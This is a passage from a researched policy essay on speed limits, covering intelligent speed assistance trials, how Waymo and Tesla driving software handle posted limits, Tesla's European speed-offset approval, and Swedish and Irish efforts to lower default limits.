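A fixed margin is also largest relative to the limit where pedestrians are most at risk. It allows 31 mph on a 20 mph street, 55 percent over the limit, and 61 mph on a 50 mph road, only 22 percent over. Severe speeding fell by 82 percent on 50 mph roads but by only 50 percent on 25 mph streets. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest the city try a 20 percent margin on every road, which would allow 24 mph on a 20 mph street.

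Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reports that drivers of the first 50 vehicles disabled the speed cap hundreds of times in the first four months. Even 1,000 times would average only five per vehicle per month.

London has active ISA on about half of its buses. On two routes that Transport for London studied, the share of time buses spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 15 to 1 percent on one and from 18 to 3 percent on the other. These results may not carry over to private cars, because bus drivers work for an employer that chooses the equipment and can discipline them for misusing it.

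The largest trial of ISA took place in Sweden between 1999 and 2002. Lie's *Speed assistance in modern cars and trucks* reports that it involved 5,000 vehicles in four areas. Drivers used various forms of ISA, some for more than a year, and IIHS notes that speeding violations fell with every form. In a smaller American study, frequent speeders volunteered to drive with a warning that came on at 8 mph over the limit, and they spent less time above that threshold.

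The evidence from private drivers is weaker than these results suggest. The Accelerating Technology Working Group's *Recommendations for vehicle-based approaches to prevent speeding* (2023), written by American safety specialists and industry representatives, points out that much of this evidence comes from volunteers driving old European prototypes. People who volunteer to have their speed controlled are probably more willing than others to slow down, even if they often speed.

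Estimates of lives saved are mostly projections. The European research project PROSPER forecast 19 to 28 percent fewer deaths across six countries if buyers could choose whether to have ISA, and 26 to 50 percent fewer if governments required it. A system that drivers can switch off may have an effect closer to the voluntary forecast, even though the law requires every new car to have it.

### Wrong limits and switched-off systems

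A system can pass the EU's accuracy test and still be wrong often enough to irritate its driver. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, checked three cars on real roads. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports two measures of their accuracy:

| | Correct by distance | Correct where the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
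| Best car | 98% | 90% |
| Worst car | 91% | 74% |

Measuring accuracy by distance hides short errors. Suppose a 100 km route has 50 changes of limit, and the car gets ten of them wrong for half a kilometre each. It has the right limit for 95 percent of the distance but at only 80 percent of the changes, which are the moments when drivers most need the information.

All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 or 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control uses a wrong limit, the car may brake or accelerate harshly. Euro NCAP, which publishes European car safety ratings, greatly expanded its road tests of these systems in 2026. Its *On-road driving* explains that reading a limit too high can be dangerous and reading it too low can frustrate drivers. In New York, engineers had to correct the map by hand where roads run side by side or one above the other.

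Three cars are too few to represent the market, but the worst result helps explain why drivers might lose patience. Which?, a British consumer organisation, reported that many people turn off driver aids because they find them useless, distracting or dangerous. National Highways' *Influencing the uptake of in-vehicle safety technologies and quantifying impacts* also found that some drivers disable systems they consider intrusive. Both findings cover driver aids in general, so they don't show how many drivers switch off ISA.

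Much better data should exist, because EU rules required manufacturers to report how much drivers travelled with ISA on and off, and how often they overrode the limit. National authorities had to send combined figures to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. Separate figures for each kind of warning could show whether drivers tolerate a resisting pedal better than a beep.

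In an IIHS survey of 1,802 American drivers, 64 percent said they would accept a system that only warned them, and about half said they would accept one that stopped them from accelerating past the limit. Frequent speeders were less willing to accept either. If the same people are more likely to switch ISA off, it will slow general traffic less than the fleet trials suggest, and the fastest drivers may slow down least.

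### What a limit means when cars enforce it

Authorities often set a limit knowing that many drivers will exceed it and that police will allow a margin. If cars keep drivers from exceeding the posted limit, the same limit becomes stricter in practice.

The table shows the effect on Mill Road, the invented street with a 30 mph limit and an average speed of 32 mph. The assumptions are that nobody overrides the system, that drivers who would have exceeded the limit travel exactly at it, and that drivers already below the limit keep their current speeds.

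| Limit that cars enforce | Drivers who must slow down | New average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 8% | 31.8 mph |
| 35 mph | 30% | 30.9 mph |
| 30 mph (present limit) | 63% | 28.6 mph |
| 20 mph | 98% | 20.0 mph |

Enforcing the present limit would slow traffic by 3.4 mph, about as much as Wales achieved on its through roads by lowering the limit from 30 to 20 mph. With New York's margin of 11 mph, cars on Mill Road could still reach 41 mph, and only about 6 percent of drivers would have to slow down.

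#### The argument for raising limits

If police act only at 35 mph on a 30 mph street, the authority has arguably accepted 35 as the real limit. Limiting cars to 30 there would then tighten the rule without a public decision, so the sign should change to 35. Philip Hammond reasoned similarly about Britain's motorways when half of drivers were breaking the 70 mph limit.

In the Florence School of Regulation's *Speed and Speed Management in Road Safety Policy* (2020), Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds expects drivers to resent ISA if it holds them to limits that make no sense, and wants authorities to review the limit on every road. One example of such a limit is a 30 km/h roadworks sign on a 110 km/h motorway on a Sunday, when nobody is working. Most drivers now ignore such a sign. If only some cars obeyed it, they would be much slower than the traffic around them, which could be more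 dangerous than having no sign.

But police allow a margin for practical reasons, so the margin does not mean that the higher speed is safe. The case for a higher number is reasonable on a motorway with barriers if officials set the limit low because they expected drivers to exceed it by 10 mph. It is much weaker on a street where the limit is based on the speed at which a pedestrian can survive being hit by a car.

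The effect of raising the limit also depends on when the town does it. On Mill Road, a 35 mph limit that every car enforced would still slow traffic by about 1 mph, because it would hold back the fastest drivers. But if the town raised the limit while most cars lacked ISA, drivers of those cars could exceed the new limit by their usual margin, and traffic would probably speed up.

#### The argument for lower limits

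Carsten also expects ISA to make low limits far more useful. Once most cars have it, 30 km/h zones should need little enforcement, and a city could introduce them everywhere at low cost without building speed humps. Authorities could also post lower limits before sharp bends and rural junctions and expect drivers to slow down.

Built-in speed control would answer two of the main objections to a 20 mph sign on a street like Mill Road, that it would hardly slow traffic and that it would make most drivers offenders. If cars kept to 20 by themselves, the average speed would fall by 12 mph. The Power Model and the exponential model both predict that a drop of that size would cut injury crashes by at least two-thirds, though most of the studies behind the models involved much smaller changes in speed.

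Drivers would also lose much more time. A trip along Mill Road would take about 68 seconds longer at an average of 20 mph than at 32, whereas the Welsh limit added 17 seconds per mile on through roads. Some people may accept low limits today because they can exceed them a little without being fined. If their cars prevented this, a 20 mph limit could save more lives than it does now but be harder to enact.

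## Automated vehicles and the speed limit

An automated driving system drives without human supervision, so the company that programs it decides whether the car obeys the limit. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, keeps its cars to the posted limit almost all the time. Tesla lets its cars go faster, in its own taxi service and in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which it sells to private owners. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads, but it counts as driver assistance because a human must watch the road and remains responsible.

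### A fixed constraint or one cost among several

A planning program in an automated car can compare many possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds and choose the one with the lowest cost. The cost might include delay, harsh braking and closeness to other vehicles. Engineers can add the speed limit L in two ways. If they make it a fixed constraint, the program discards every plan in which the speed v exceeds L. If they make it a cost, the program keeps those plans but adds a penalty, such as c(v − L)². Suppose each extra km/h saves time worth b. The cheapest speed is then

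v = L + b/(2c)

With b at 1 and c at 0.1, the car drives 5 km/h over the limit whether the limit is 30 or 110 km/h. Raising c to 1 cuts the excess to 0.5 km/h. A penalty lets the car briefly exceed the limit to finish a lane change, but the car may also speed when there is no need.

In *Past the limit* (2023), Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the applicable speed limit. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* reports that the cars may go slightly over the limit, for example to change lanes, and drive below it near construction.

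Tesla relies more on learning. *Article 39*, its safety case for European regulators, describes a neural network that imitates skilled human drivers. Tesla argues that such a network doesn't fit rules written for deterministic software. Skilled drivers often speed, so a network that copies them may learn to speed too. Tesla also sets a maximum speed for the car based on the detected limit, but the driver or the software can raise that maximum.

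Temporary signs are harder because they may not be on the map. Waymo says its cars account for temporary limits at schools and roadworks. Tesla combines map data with cameras. On test routes in six European cities, its safety drivers had to intervene at 68 of 3,539 digital speed signs, or about 2 percent. A driverless taxi has no supervising driver to correct such errors.

| Vehicle | Speed above the posted limit |
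|---|---|
| Waymo taxi | Slightly, in cases such as a lane change |
| Tesla taxi | Videos show 5 mph or more |
| Tesla FSD, United States | Depends on a preset driving profile |
| Tesla FSD, Europe, from April 2026 | Up to 50%, if the driver chose it |
| The same system, after the November 2026 change | Up to 10%, reset to zero at each start |

American Tesla owners used to set the margin over the speed limit themselves. In October 2025 Tesla replaced that setting with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Electrek (2026) reports that Sloth keeps the car below the limit. The reviewer wanted the old setting back, arguing that "nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" while other traffic does 60.

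### Tesla's request in Europe

Tesla's FSD does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, so the company asked for five exemptions. The fifth would let the car exceed the detected limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave the system provisional approval on 10 April 2026 and stressed that the driver remains responsible. Other EU countries could recognise that approval while they waited for an EU-wide vote.

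The approved system had two speed functions. Contextual Max Speed adjusted the car's maximum to the traffic around it. Speed Offset let the driver choose a margin of up to 50 percent above the speed limit, which allowed 45 km/h on a 30 km/h street. The car did not always use the whole margin, according to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, and on Finnish motorways it could not exceed 120 km/h.

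Traficom reported two reasons for the offset: the system sometimes misreads the limit and the car would otherwise travel too slowly, and Tesla said a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. The first reason only weakly supports a permanent margin of 50 percent, because a driver who notices an error can press the accelerator. The second is stronger, but it also applies when the car has read the limit correctly and everyone else is speeding.

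In a letter quoted in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), Sweden's road authority objected that automated speeding "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" of automation. Danish and Estonian officials replied that the driver is still responsible. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked governments to reject both speed functions.

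A Brussels group, Johanna.be, tested Tesla's FSD over about 400 km in July. Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* that the car exceeded the limit on 55 percent of the 30 km/h sections, averaging 44 km/h. That is close to the 45 km/h that the largest speed offset allowed, although misread signs could also explain some of the speeding. The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and one short test can't establish how owners use the system.

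Germany's transport ministry then proposed a compromise, agreeing to support EU approval with a maximum margin of 10 percent and arguing that speeding slightly can sometimes help traffic flow (Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). RDW approved the 10 percent margin on 3 November at Tesla's request (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The other speed functions are now off by default, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Finland recognised the approval nine days later (Vimal (2026), in *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*).

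The EU as a whole had not decided by early December. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a vote might take place on 15 December. Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65 percent of the EU's population. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that twelve countries had recognised the Dutch decision, but that the parties still considered further technical changes necessary. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

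The 10 percent margin resembles the one suggested for British police, but police can change their tolerance informally, whereas this margin would be part of a vehicle approval. It could also spread to other cars. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the EU authorises the exemption, the Commission must propose matching changes to the UN rule. Traficom expects that process to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. The exemption could therefore raise permitted speeds in a way that is hard to reverse, since removing the margin would then mean changing a general rule instead of letting one company's temporary approval lapse.

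### American regulators

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not need prior approval for its speed profiles. Federal regulators usually act afterwards, through investigations and recalls. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with an earlier version of FSD. Regulators were concerned, among other things, that the system could respond inadequately to changes in posted limits and to drivers who set a speed above them. Tesla fixed the problem with a software update.

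Regulators have also looked into Mad Max, which reportedly drives at up to 85 mph (Magid, *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*). Neither the recall nor that inquiry set a maximum for how far above the speed limit a car may drive, so American regulators have dealt with particular behaviour but have not settled the question Europe is about to vote on.

### Whether a car should match the traffic

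Some argue that automated cars should match the speed of traffic because a slower car forces others to brake or overtake. This argument draws on the Solomon curve, which is weak evidence that slow drivers crash more. The difference in speed is also often small. On Mill Road, the invented street, a car keeping to the 30 mph limit would be 2 mph slower than the typical driver, and about 37 percent of drivers would be driving at or below the limit.

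The argument is stronger on roads where nearly everyone speeds, but even there drivers already cope with larger differences in speed. A lorry limited to 90 km/h on a French motorway is 40 km/h slower than a car at the 130 km/h limit, although lorries mostly stay in the slow lane and other drivers expect them to be slow.

Going faster also makes crashes worse. Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025), in *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, give estimates for a road with a 30 mph limit:

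| Crash | Serious injury risk at 30 mph | Risk if the car is doing 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, two cars | 9% | 18% if one speeds, 32% if both do |
| Car and pedestrian | 22% | 45% |
| Car and cyclist | 9% | 22% |

Matching traffic would have to prevent a lot of crashes between cars to make up for this on a street with many pedestrians.

Tesla examined 708 moments in Europe when its software had raised the maximum speed and the car was exceeding the detected limit. After Tesla excluded slow traffic, 680 remained. In 98 percent of those, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. This suggests that the software seldom drives faster than surrounding traffic. But every sample had another vehicle nearby, and Tesla did not test whether the car would have been safer at the limit.

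Tesla also reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with FSD than when people drive its cars with active safety features. Because this compares FSD with human driving, it doesn't measure how exceeding the speed limit affects FSD's safety. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, all of which may affect when owners turn the system on.

#### Do law-abiding cars slow the drivers behind them?

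On a road with one lane each way and no chance to overtake, a single car travelling at the limit can hold back a queue. If one car in ten always obeys the limit, a driver with five cars ahead in the queue has a 41 percent chance of being behind at least one that does (1 − 0.9⁵). On a wider road, many drivers would pass the slower car.

The available estimates are of little help in judging the size of this effect. Campolettano and colleagues cite research from the Swedish institute VTI on vehicles with automatic speed limiting inside set areas. The researchers estimated that the 85th-percentile speed would fall significantly even if only 10 percent of vehicles complied, but would come close to the limit only if more than 70 percent did.

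Simple arithmetic gives much the same pattern even if compliant vehicles don't slow the traffic behind them. On Mill Road, if one vehicle in ten kept to 30 mph and the others drove as before, the 85th-percentile speed would fall from 38 to about 37.6 mph. With 70 percent complying, it would be about 32 mph. The VTI estimates are therefore not good evidence that compliant cars slow other vehicles.

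Waymo may already have the data to measure how its cars affect the speed of traffic behind them. Its researchers recorded only oncoming traffic because their own cars might influence vehicles going the same way. Comparing the speeds of cars behind a Waymo with those of oncoming cars on the same stretch would help show whether there is an effect, as long as traffic normally moves at similar speeds in both directions.

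### What full compliance might save

Campolettano and colleagues used the sensors on Waymo's taxis to measure the speeds of oncoming vehicles on straight city streets in Phoenix and San Francisco over two dry weekdays in September 2024. They kept only data from stretches where traffic was flowing freely, which left more than a million passes by vehicles along sections of road. They filtered the Waymo cars' own speeds in the same way and used them to represent a fleet that always obeys the limit.

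Between 33 and 49 percent of human drivers were speeding, depending on the city and the limit. The 85th-percentile speed was 3.6 to 7.2 mph above the limit. The researchers estimated that full compliance with the limit would prevent 27 to 43 percent of deaths and 18 to 30 percent of serious injuries, depending on the road. Across the streets studied, deaths would fall by about 30 percent, or 82 a year, 75 of them in the Phoenix area.

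All three researchers worked for Waymo, which benefits commercially from the idea that obeying the limit saves lives, but they declared no competing interests. The paper's figures for how many people speed are plausible, since other surveys also find speeding common. Its estimate of lives saved depends much more on the model than those figures do.

The usual exponential model uses only the change in mean speed. Campolettano and colleagues instead divided drivers into 12 speed bands and calculated the risk in each, using a method Elvik proposed in 2019. On San Francisco's 30 mph streets, 38 percent of drivers exceeded the limit and about 12 percent exceeded it by more than 5 mph. If speeds there follow a bell curve, holding every speeding driver to 30 mph would lower the mean by about 1.5 mph, and the usual model would predict roughly 18 percent fewer deaths. The paper's estimate for those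 streets is 34 percent, nearly twice as large.

Calculating risk by speed band makes sense because the fastest drivers cause a disproportionate share of the harm. But the coefficient comes from studies of average traffic speeds, and the risk curve for individual drivers may be slightly less steep. The researchers also applied speeds from free-flowing traffic to all deaths on these streets, including any that happened in slower traffic. On the other hand, they left out the fastest roads, which account for about half of fatal collisions in the two areas. A Swedish study that used only mean speeds estimated that full compliance would prevent 20 percent of deaths nationally.

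A small fleet can save few lives by obeying the speed limit. By the paper's estimates, compliance saves one life for every 196 million miles driven in Phoenix and every 164 million in San Francisco. Waymo had driven 31 million miles in the two cities by the end of September 2024, so obeying the limit would have prevented about 0.17 deaths. That figure excludes any other safety advantage of its cars and any effect on drivers behind them. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in ordinary cars could save the same lives without automation, if drivers left it on.

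### Laws that follow capability

As automated systems have improved, regulators have let them drive faster. In 2020, countries in the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which let a car drive itself on motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h, mainly in traffic jams. Since January 2023, an amendment has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 26 m to stop from 60 km/h and 100 m from 130 km/h, so the faster system has to detect obstacles much farther ahead.

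Better technology therefore led to automated vehicles being allowed to drive faster, but posted speed limits did not change. The regulation also requires the system to obey local traffic rules, including speed limits.

Penalties have been slower to adapt to driverless cars. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Sherwood News that these cars don't face the tickets or jail that deter people. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't ticket anyone because the car had no driver.

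Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has let police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no fixed fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. Texas has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences since 2017. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for offences such as speeding while the car drives itself, and makes the company answerable to the regulator.

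The threat of losing a permit is probably a stronger deterrent to speeding than a ticket. If a ticket costs $200 and police catch one speeding trip in a thousand, the expected fine is 20 cents a trip, which a company could accept as a cost of saving time. Losing the right to operate in California would cost far more, but the threat works only if regulators are willing to take away a permit for ordinary speeding.

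#### Expecting more of human drivers

Applying strict rules only to automated cars could put them at a disadvantage. On Mill Road, an automated taxi that keeps to 30 mph takes two minutes to cover the mile, while a person driving at 38 mph takes 95 seconds. Passengers in a hurry may choose the human driver, which will give the taxi company a reason to ask for permission to exceed the limit too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, has proposed that governments also expect more of human drivers. Enforcing existing rules more consistently for all drivers would reduce the advantage of breaking them and save lives long before automated cars are common.

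Ideal enforcement is whatever best serves the purpose of the law, so expecting more does not have to mean perfect enforcement, in which every violation brings a penalty. Ideal enforcement might ignore a driver who drifts to 31 mph on a hill, excuse one who speeds up to avoid a collision, and reliably punish one who drives 45 mph past a school.

Automated cars make this difference harder to ignore because they can record their own speed continuously. A regulator with access to those records could find every violation, and would then have to decide which ones matter.

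### Cheaper travel time and separate limits

If being able to work or sleep on the way reduced the value of passengers' travel time by 30 percent, the optimal speed would fall by about 7 percent. Two things would weaken this effect.

Even if passengers in driverless cars value their travel time less, the best speed may fall only slightly, partly because the vehicle's time still costs money. Suppose an hour is worth $20 to the passenger and $10 to the taxi company, which could use the car for another trip. If the passenger's figure falls by 30 percent, the total falls from $30 to $24, and the best speed falls by only about 4 percent. People who drive themselves also get no benefit. If one car in ten is driverless and the value of time falls by 30 percent only in those cars, the best speed for the road as a whole falls by about 0.6 percent. Easier travel could also persuade people to travel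 farther, adding crashes that a slightly lower speed might not offset.

A government could instead set separate limits for automated vehicles. Many countries already set lower limits for lorries than for cars. The government could send the limits to the vehicles through a digital map, without new signs, and vary them by street or time of day. An automated car might slow to near walking pace beside parked cars, as Rizzi and colleagues recommend, while human drivers kept to 30 km/h.

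A lower speed limit for automated cars alone would put the strictest limit on cars that may already be safer. If it made automated trips noticeably slower, some people would go back to driving themselves, and the road could become more dangerous. Human drivers stuck behind slow automated cars might also overtake where they shouldn't. The benefit would be greatest on short stretches where pedestrians may be hidden from view, since slowing down there adds only a few seconds to a trip.

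A faster car can be more dangerous than a slower one even if both stop in the same distance. This weakens an argument some people might make for raising the limit instead, that a car that reacts half a second sooner can go about 10 km/h faster without needing more room to stop. If a child steps out 8 m ahead, a driver doing 40 km/h hits the child at that speed, before the brakes have acted, whereas an automated car doing 50 km/h brakes for the last metre and hits the child at 48 km/h.

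Higher limits for automated vehicles are also a problem where those vehicles share the road with other traffic. A pedestrian judging a gap may not know which cars are allowed to go faster. In a head-on crash, the danger depends on both vehicles, and the oncoming one may have no automatic braking. A higher limit would make more sense on a motorway lane that only automated vehicles can use, although the authority would have to justify closing that lane to everyone else.

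## What a safety-driven tightening would require

Legislators have tightened two other limits on driving over several decades, one on drivers' blood alcohol and one on pollution from new cars, and both have stayed tight.

### The drink-driving limit

Many American states once set the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.15 percent, and later at 0.10. Two states adopted 0.08 in 1983, but most still had 0.10 in 2000, even though Congress had offered extra money to states that changed. That October, Congress switched to a penalty. A state without a 0.08 limit by October 2003 would lose 2 percent of certain federal highway funds, and the loss would grow by 2 percentage points a year to 8 percent. States that adopted the limit within four years would get the money back. By August 2005, the 0.08 limit was in force in all fifty states.

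Congress had also used highway funding to impose the 55 mph speed limit, which it later repealed, so money alone can't explain why the alcohol limit lasted. The alcohol limit more likely lasted because it inconvenienced few people. On an ordinary day, hardly any drivers have a blood alcohol level between 0.08 and 0.10 percent, whereas huge numbers drove faster than 55 mph. The harm from drunk driving is also easier to trace than the harm from a little extra speed. A blood test after a crash can establish that the driver was drunk, and campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving could name the victims, but it is much harder to prove that an extra 5 km/h made a crash fatal.

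Utah went further and lowered its blood alcohol limit to 0.05 percent on 30 December 2018. In a 2022 evaluation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration compared 2019 with 2016, the last full year before the state passed the law. Fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8 percent in Utah and 5.6 percent in the rest of the country. About a fifth of the drinkers surveyed said they had changed their habits.

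The result is promising but rests on one year in Utah, a small state, where fatal crashes fell from 259 to 225. If crashes happen independently, the uncertainty due to chance puts Utah's fall between roughly 4 and 33 percent, a range that just includes the national figure. The pandemic then made later years hard to compare.

### Emission standards for new cars

The European Union has tightened its car emission standards in steps since Euro 1 in 1992. The limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell from 0.50 grams per kilometre under Euro 3, in 2000, to 0.08 under Euro 6, which covered all new cars from 2015. Legislators adopted the Euro 6 limits in 2007, seven years before new models had to meet them. Manufacturers are responsible for meeting the standards, so someone who drives a 2005 car does not break the law when they change.

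But manufacturers found ways to pass the laboratory test with cars that emitted several times the limit on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the test. The EU added an on-road test from 2017. New standards also do not always lower the limits. Euro 7, adopted in 2024, left most exhaust limits for cars unchanged.

| | Alcohol limit | Emission standard | Speed limit |
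|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Driver | Manufacturer | Driver |
| Vehicles covered | All at once | New ones only | All at once |
| Main cost to people who obey | Planning a ride home | Dearer cars | Longer journeys |
| Drivers who must change their habits | Few | None | Often most |
| Variation from street to street | None | None | A great deal |

A lower speed limit would apply to all drivers, as the alcohol limit does, but many more of them would break it. A government could follow the approach of emissions law and require speed control in new cars several years before it lowers the limit. The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance (ISA) are a partial example, because drivers can still override the system.

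### A stated safety goal

The Swedish government wants no more than 133 road deaths in 2030, and the EU is aiming for nearly none by 2050 (Sternlund, *Målanalys och scenarier 2030*). Sweden had 203 deaths in 2025, ten fewer than the year before, according to the minutes of a meeting of Swedish road safety organisations (Mörk 2026, *GNS möte nr 2 2026*). Serious injuries rose by about 5 percent. To reach 133, deaths would have to fall by 8 percent every year, but in 2025 they fell by less than 5 percent.

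Officials and researchers have also started to work out what speeds the 2050 goal implies, as the basis for a national speed map. Rizzi's *Vad är säkra hastigheter för ett fordon med modellår 2030* applies the 2023 boundary speeds to existing roads. The limit would be 6 km/h on town streets where pedestrians may be present and 40 to 80 km/h on rural roads, while motorway limits would hardly change.

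Such a map also serves as a list of road works, because a town or road authority could justify a higher speed by removing the danger. For example, on rural roads where a moose could step out, Rizzi and colleagues recommend at most 60 km/h without a fence or clear sightlines. They would allow 80 km/h if the authority cleared the roadside so that a car could detect the animal sooner.

Rizzi concludes that nearly eliminating deaths is incompatible with trading safety against mobility. The Swedish government has not ruled out that trade-off. In *Uppdrag att utveckla arbetet med hastighetsanpassningar*, it ordered Trafikverket, the national road authority, to report the economic effects of its speed reductions, look for ways to keep journeys practical and propose alternatives such as new technology. Both positions are defensible, but they lead to very different speed limits. A target for deaths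 will not settle any dispute about a limit unless ministers also say how much travel time they would give up to reach it.

A single national total can also hide who benefits. Mörk records that better crash protection has cut the risk of death in a car by 85 percent since the 1980s, whereas automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists cuts the risk of hitting them by only 20 to 25 percent. Deaths among cyclists have not fallen in fifteen years. A government that wants lower limits in towns should have a separate goal for people outside cars, because fewer deaths inside cars could make the total look good enough.

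### A measurable trigger

Suppose a law lowered the default limit in towns once cars with proven speed control and pedestrian braking accounted for 60 percent of traffic. The government would need to measure that share by distance driven instead of by registered cars, because new cars tend to cover more kilometres. It would also need evidence from real crashes that these systems work, because the diesel emissions scandal showed that laboratory results can be misleading.

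Swedish investigators have had trouble getting that evidence. Most cars have a recorder that stores the impact speed and which safety systems activated. Trafikverket's *2023 års redovisning av trafiksäkerhetsarbetet inom vägtrafiken* (2023) reports that the agency had the equipment to read these recorders after fatal crashes but could do so only if the police asked. They seldom did, and never when a driver had died alone in a single-vehicle crash. The agency said it could not evaluate new safety systems without regular access to the recorders.

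A trigger could also postpone a lower limit for decades. If it required every Swedish car to be a 2030 model or newer, the limit wouldn't fall until about 2050. Rizzi and colleagues doubt that, without outside pressure, motorcycles will get speed control that riders can't override, so a trigger that included every vehicle might never be met.

Opponents of lower limits could use the same evidence to argue that proven braking justifies a higher limit. That argument would have some merit on undivided roads, since better cars raised the Swedish boundary speed for head-on crashes. The law would have to specify in advance the type of road, the type of crash, and what happens when the share reaches the threshold.

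### A body with power to act

Trafikverket can lower the limit on particular state roads, but it can't change the national default of 50 km/h in towns. In 2023 it asked the government to make that default 40 km/h and to simplify the rules for 30 km/h areas. Another state agency had proposed 40 km/h in 2017. In May 2026 the insurer Folksam was recommending 30 km/h in all Swedish towns, with exceptions for large through roads that have separate paths for walking and cycling.

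The agency with the expertise can therefore only make requests. Giving it the final say would make limits quicker to change, but then voters could not remove the people who had lengthened their journeys. One compromise would be to give ministers a fixed time to either accept the agency's proposal or publish their reasons for refusing, though they could still refuse every time.

### A change of default

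Ireland has tried both ways of lowering limits in quick succession. A government review in 2023 proposed three lower defaults, as ETSC (2023) summarised:

- from 100 to 80 km/h on national secondary roads;
- from 80 to 60 km/h on local rural roads;
- to 30 km/h on urban roads, where the default was 50.

Councils could set higher limits on roads they judged safe. A minister told the Irish parliament that the government would phase in the plan over two years (Oireachtas, 2024), and legislation followed that year.

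Ireland lowered its default rural speed limit on 7 February 2025. No council had to pass a bye-law, and the change covered about 2,500 km of road in one county, according to Cavan County Council's *Speed limit changes*. The minister later said the new limit affected 80 percent of the national road network (Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 97* (2026)).

The urban default was supposed to follow by the end of June, but the government dropped it because Irish law had no definition of an urban area for setting speed limits. Dublin Inquirer's *Default speed limits in urban areas were set to be reduced* reports that councillors were "gobsmacked", and that one accused the minister of shifting responsibility to councils. Each council now has to map its built-up areas, consult the public and win a majority vote. Councils have until 31 March 2027, according to the Irish Department of Transport's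 *Minister for Transport directs review of urban speed limits* (2025).

Councils have made uneven progress. Cork's council voted in November 2026 to lower limits in many parts of the city (Cork Independent, *Speed limits to change across the city*, 2026), although the local Green Party had complained of "gaps" in the proposed zones (Collins, *Cork Greens welcome proposed 30km/h zones across Cork*, 2026). Later that month, County Galway approved 30 km/h limits in towns including Tuam, Headford and Athenry and in 39 housing estates. Some smaller towns and villages did not meet the criteria, according to *New speed limits not enough to stop dangerous drivers* (Tuam Herald, 2026).

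Even if every council meets the deadline, the urban change will have taken three and a half years from the review. Wales took 14 months from legislation to a nationwide default, as Love 30's *Campaign For Lower Speed Limits* notes. The Irish government can fairly argue that local engineers know their streets and that a local vote gives the limits more legitimacy, but a default could also have allowed local judgement by letting councils vote for exceptions.

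The missing definition was an avoidable problem. England ties its 30 mph default to the spacing of street lamps, and Spain ties its 30 km/h default to the number of lanes. Neither feature is a very good measure of danger, but drivers, courts and car software can all check for both. A default defined this crudely will cover some roads it doesn't suit, so councils need to identify the exceptions before the limit changes.

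### Accurate digital limits

When a limit changes, someone has to update the cars. *Färdplan digitaliserat vägsystem* (Johansson, 2024), a Swedish roadmap for digital roads, lists digital traffic rules and pooling data from several road authorities among the tasks ahead. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require councils to supply their traffic orders in digital form.

Ireland's urban limits will be hard to map accurately because each council chooses when its bye-laws take effect. Mapmakers can't update the whole country at once, as they could if a national default changed. Galway has also approved 30 km/h limits at 41 schools that apply only at certain times, and a map without those times would be wrong for part of every school day.

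The law could bar councils from enforcing a new limit until they had published it in a national database, which would give officials a strong reason to keep the data current. But a council with few staff might then leave a dangerous road at its old limit for months because of the paperwork.

### Street design and enforcement

When Galway's councillors debated their new limits, several asked for ramps and some called the changes a waste of money, according to the Tuam Herald. The Irish government had set aside €20 million to support the new urban limits, including the cost of poles and signs. That averages about €650,000 for each of Ireland's 31 councils, too little to rebuild many streets.

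However, a lower limit can make some street works easier. In Baldoyle, near Dublin, the council expected to cut down many trees so that drivers could see a new pedestrian crossing from far enough away. The Green councillor David Healy told Dublin Inquirer that a lower official limit would reduce the required viewing distance and save some of the trees.

Sweden relies heavily on speed cameras on its most dangerous rural roads. According to Trafikverket's *Speed Management*, fewer than 5 percent of vehicles exceed the limit at the cameras, and more than 70 percent of Swedes support them. Drivers may speed up again after passing a camera, so the 5 percent figure doesn't measure speeding along the whole road. The high support is more encouraging, because cameras have provoked anger elsewhere.

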